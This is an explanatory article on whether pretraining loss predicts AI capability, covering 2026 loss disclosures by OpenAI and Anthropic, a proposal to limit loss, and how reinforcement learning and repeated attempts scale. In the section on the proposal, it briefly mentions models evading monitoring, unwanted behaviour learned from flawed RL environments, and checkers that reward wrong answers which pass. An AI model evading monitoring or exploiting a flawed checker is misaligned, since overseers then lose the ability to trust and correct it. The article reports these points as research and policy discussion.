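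Scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to predict, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers listed. Suppose a model gives 10% to the right option and 12% to a wrong one, with the rest going to words that aren't options. A better model gives them 20% and 22%. Its loss on that question is 0.69 lower, but it still gets the question wrong.

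A model with lower loss after pretraining can even perform worse after later stages of training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. The paper attributes this to parameters becoming more sensitive to any further change. The result comes from one small model with an extreme ratio of tokens to parameters, but many developers now train small models at such ratios.

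Loss predicts average ability well among models trained in similar ways, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular model can do a particular task. Until late 2026, outsiders could check this only on small or open-weight models, because the leading companies kept their losses secret.

### The reported stall in pretraining

In November 2024, Reuters reported Ilya Sutskever's view that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported the same month that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

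Two years later, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out code, so these reports can be tested. For two of the models, the table adds more exact figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
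| When models began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 |

The reports were right about OpenAI's results at the time. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by only 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which was a much larger model. OpenAI then made little further progress on loss for most of 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models therefore improved over those years almost entirely through later stages of training.

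The reports were wrong if they meant that pretraining had reached a limit. The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 1,000-token file of code about 10⁶⁵ times more probable, though the difference looks small. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring rather than plateauing, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation. That is a fair reading of 2026, but it slightly overstates the progress in earlier years.

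### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's losses, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

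Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the loss falls. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

The faster fall could be due to AI speeding up AI research or, more ordinarily, to OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation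 and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The average rate over the whole period is lower. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the models with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or a little over 0.04 a year. This is consistent with catching up, but also with a real acceleration after a slow start.

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, help a little in choosing between the two explanations. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's explanation accounts for a smaller bend at Anthropic, since a company that never stalled had less to catch up on. It doesn't account for there being a bend at all, so something else may have contributed. Anthropic's curve ends with three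 unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the last has a much lower loss than the models before it.

The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out code. All the models were tested on the same code, but a few unusual files could still make some models' gains look larger than they were.

OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens contained 5% more code on average, a model that was no better at predicting code would have gone from a loss of 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the change of tokenizer would partly explain the apparent stall. It could explain the later fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

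Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, raised a more serious objection. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. The chart would then reflect the shift toward code rather than a general improvement. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three losses rose and fell together across models, and it made little difference which one he used to predict ability.

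Ivanov's test shows that open-weight models that are good at predicting code are usually good at predicting other text too. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI could have moved much further toward code in 2026 than the developers of those models did. Only OpenAI's losses on ordinary text would settle the question.

The AI100 report, from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, says that scaling is reaching its limits. OpenAI's losses fit that view from 2023 to 2025 but not in 2026, at least if "scaling" means progress in pretraining generally. If it means progress from more compute and data alone, the chart can't test the claim, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent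 gains, which suggests that such a chart would look different from a simple scaling law.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it doesn't capture the effects of later training. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers score a model's attempts and reinforce the best ones. This can improve the model's problem-solving a lot while barely changing its loss.

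To show this, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Indexes of this kind estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question or benchmark. Epoch AI describes the method for a similar index of mathematics:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

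| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they score 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's scale with nearly the same loss. Twenty points is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The effect is smaller for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which, according to oaoage, had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

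GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also answers without long reasoning, but lower than o1 and o3, which were trained to reason. Among models that answer in a similar way, the one with the lower loss did better, but training in reasoning added more to the score than that difference in loss did.

If lower loss means greater capability, then when loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026, capability should have sped up too. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching bend. Public scores from the first weeks after the bend also show no clear acceleration. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December, a rate of about 12 points a year. It reached 159 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of about 15. Each score has an uncertainty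 of around two points, so the two rates are indistinguishable.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. They suggest that OpenAI mainly improved the second ability up to 2025, then improved the first much more in 2026. Both abilities raise a capability index, so it could rise steadily while the source of the improvement changed. METR calls this a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its reports.

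The comparison also depends on how capability is measured. Epoch AI found that reasoning models sped up progress on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It saw no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI had only a year of earlier results for comparison, but ability at a fixed loss may have risen much less in areas where answers are hard to check.

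Ivanov put a number on the improvement that loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted a simple formula to their scores:

ECI score = constant + (effect of loss) × loss + (effect of time) × release date

He adjusted the losses so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't matter. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so ability at fixed loss rose

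6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, falling loss accounts for roughly the other half of the progress.

The sample has only nineteen models, and newer models usually have lower losses, so the effects of time and loss are hard to separate. Ivanov found larger changes when he used models from a single developer, though 52% stayed within the margin of error. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Because he included only reasoning models, his estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss.

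### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal for pacing AI development. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but has three objections to using loss as the limit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behavior people don't want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments,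 and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing losses between companies would take some care even if everyone were honest. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If a company's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than OpenAI's from the same code, its equivalent of an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.90 would have a loss of 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token would fix this. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces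 the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be as capable as any other model.

Ivanov's estimate also suggests that if such a limit stopped loss from falling and everything else continued as before, open-weight models would still improve at about half their current rate. Developers would probably move people and compute into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown would be smaller. They could also spend the wait finding better ways to train models, then use those methods once the limit rose, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes in summarizing Anthropic's reply.

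## Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answering

OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o even though their loss was almost the same, so their advantage can't have come from predicting human text better. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning and let them write much more before answering. Both methods take a lot of compute, but neither needs more human text.

### One step of reinforcement learning

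Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the process in detail. They started with a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters and about 52,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 in all. An attempt could contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution.
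2. An automatic checker compared each final answer with the known one, ignoring the reasoning. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1.
3. The training program subtracted the average score for each problem from the score of every attempt at it.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

Suppose a right attempt scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. The average score is −0.5, and subtracting it from each score gives +1.5 for a right attempt and −0.5 for a wrong one. The last stage resembles pretraining, except that the model wrote the text itself and the checker's scores determine whether it learns to imitate or avoid that text.

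Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate its training data, the model's attempts at problems. One step can produce 11 million tokens of attempts, and one pass through the problems can produce 12 billion. A second pass produces different attempts because the model has changed. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips to generate attempts and the other 16 to update the parameters.

### Problems, environments and checkers

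What developers can run short of is suitable problems. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

This is close to zero when p is 50%, but 85% when p is 1% and 98% when p is 0.1%. Problems also become less useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got a better final result by permanently dropping any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. A developer who wants to keep training for long needs a supply of harder problems.

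For tasks such as fixing software, the developer also has to build an environment, with files and tools for the model to use and tests to run at the end. The checker has to be reliable because training reinforces whatever it accepts, including wrong answers that happen to pass. The checker also determines how much the model learns from each attempt. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that scores based only on the outcome take little compute but give the model little to learn from, while models that judge the intermediate reasoning use additional compute.

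### How scores rise with RL compute

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that more compute improved performance in RL, as it had in pretraining. It had increased both RL compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains, though its announcement gave no formula for this trend (OpenAI, 2025).

Developers could make such increases because RL had started with little compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates the share at about 10% for o3 and between 10% and 100% for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Once a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total compute for the training run more than fivefold.

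Khatri and colleagues measured the returns using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their formula for the share of held-out problems solved, R, after RL compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their largest run B was 1.7, which gives these values:

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
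|---|---|
| 0.1× | 2% |
| 0.5× | 24% |
| 1× | 50% |
| 2× | 76% |
| 4× | 91% |
| 10× | 98% |

This curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The gains from each doubling of compute first grow and then shrink, whereas under a power law they shrink from the start. Far above C_mid, the two formulas are almost the same because the remaining distance to the ceiling falls as a power of compute.

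A power law and an S-curve can still predict very different ceilings for the model's score. Fitted to the run's first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest part, the power law predicted that the model would eventually solve 100% of the problems. The S-curve predicted 64.5%, and the real score levelled off near 65% as the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. Excluding slightly more of the early training lowered the power law's prediction to 74% but did not change the S-curve's.

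The ceiling applies to one model and one training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

Many runs end before the S-curve flattens, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both curves to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then continued training to step 350. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Both curves were much less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics tests.

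Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern. So human data is still necessary with RL, and a larger pretraining set can make RL work better. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as total compute grew.

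These regularities may not hold for every kind of task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks other than language models to play games. Chess-style ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, but raw game scores were much harder to extrapolate. In one of the games, the best model size didn't always grow with compute. The researchers argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

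### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A trained model can also use more compute on each question. Writing ten times as many tokens before answering takes roughly ten times as much compute. OpenAI reported that o3's performance kept improving when it reasoned for longer.

Another option is to have the model try the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

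1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

A real test contains problems of different difficulty, which makes progress slower. Suppose that a model solves half the problems with a probability of 10% per attempt and the other half with a probability of 0.1%:

| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
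| 100 | >99% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

If every problem had a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts would solve 99% of the test instead of 55%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that with a long tail of ever harder problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls as a power law, k^(−α). *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving this share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. If α is 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as many.

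Forecasts of what a model would achieve with a huge number of attempts are uncertain for the same reason. Sixteen failures at a problem don't show whether the model would solve it once in a thousand attempts or never. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems to the test doesn't remove this uncertainty if the number of attempts at each stays the same.

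### Why more attempts need a checker

A correct answer among 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) states that success requires at least one correct attempt and a checker that ranks a correct one highest.

As with synthetic solutions, if 1% of attempts are right and the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts wouldn't improve that share. With a perfect checker, 500 attempts would find a right answer 99% of the time.

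*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 16 attempts on a set of hard geometry problems raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. The share for which a trained checker helped select the right answer barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarizes 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues (not the GPT-3 group), in which the chance of at least one success kept rising with more attempts in mathematics, code and formal proofs. The success rates of majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and of selection by a scoring model levelled off well below that chance.

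Computer-checked proofs and programs with thorough tests are therefore the best cases for repeated attempts, as they are for RL.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

Repeated attempts also test whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems. If the model could already solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, RL may only make that solution more common. Suppose RL raises the chance of solving one problem from 20% to 60% and lowers the chance of solving another from 1% to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 30%, but with 1,000 attempts the model now solves one problem instead of two.

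Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, with RL raising the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowering the share solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, RL raised the share solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues' chess models also showed both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, and sometimes that of wrong moves.

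Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods a model used on 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 13% of the answers after RL used a method that hadn't appeared in the answers from before RL. Sixteen answers per question are too few to show that those methods were new to the model. Whether they were new may matter little in practice, since hardly anyone can make a thousand attempts at every question.

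### The acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI compared 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year at first and about 15 points a year later. The best-fitting date for the change was April 8, 2024, after which the score rose 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

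Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. However, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, five months after the estimated change and just outside the 90% interval, which ends on August 19. RL could still explain the change, because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, the lines would meet before September. At these growth rates, a jump of 3 points would move the meeting point back to April.

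The timing still doesn't prove the cause. The fit rests on only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth acceleration would fit as well as a sudden one. In a later report, Epoch AI points out that heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more compute spent on answering all arrived within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers also kept improving their training data and methods.

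### Whether the gains spread beyond mathematics and code

If RL worked only where a computer can check the answer, it would leave out much of what people use AI for. OpenAI offered some early evidence of wider gains. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with particular strengths in programming, business and creative work. But o3 differed from o1 in many ways, including its ability to use tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on checkable problems.

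*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The test compared training on mathematics problems, graded by an answer checker, with training on chat requests, graded by a reward model (a network that scores whole responses). The table also includes General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point.

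| RL training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| 230,000 questions from many fields, answer checker | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| 5,000 chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

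These results support both sides. Mathematics training improved code as much as chat training did, and it also improved conversation. But the gains in conversation were much smaller than those from the reward model, and using 46 times as many checkable questions hardly helped. Some of the improvement may also have been easy to get, because the starting model had not been trained as an assistant.

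Other experiments found gains in some areas and losses in others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained to look things up in mathematics textbooks also got better at web research and at learning from unfamiliar documents, but got worse at carrying out procedures.

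All of these models are small, and results for the largest ones could differ. But OpenAI's chief scientist describes a similar imbalance in *An Alien Mind*, writing that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify (Pachocki, 2026). The acceleration that Epoch AI measured was likewise mostly in programming and mathematics.

The evidence suggests that training on checkable problems often helps with other tasks, but usually less than training on those tasks directly. For conversation, training directly again requires human data, because Yin and colleagues' reward model had learned from a large collection of human preferences.
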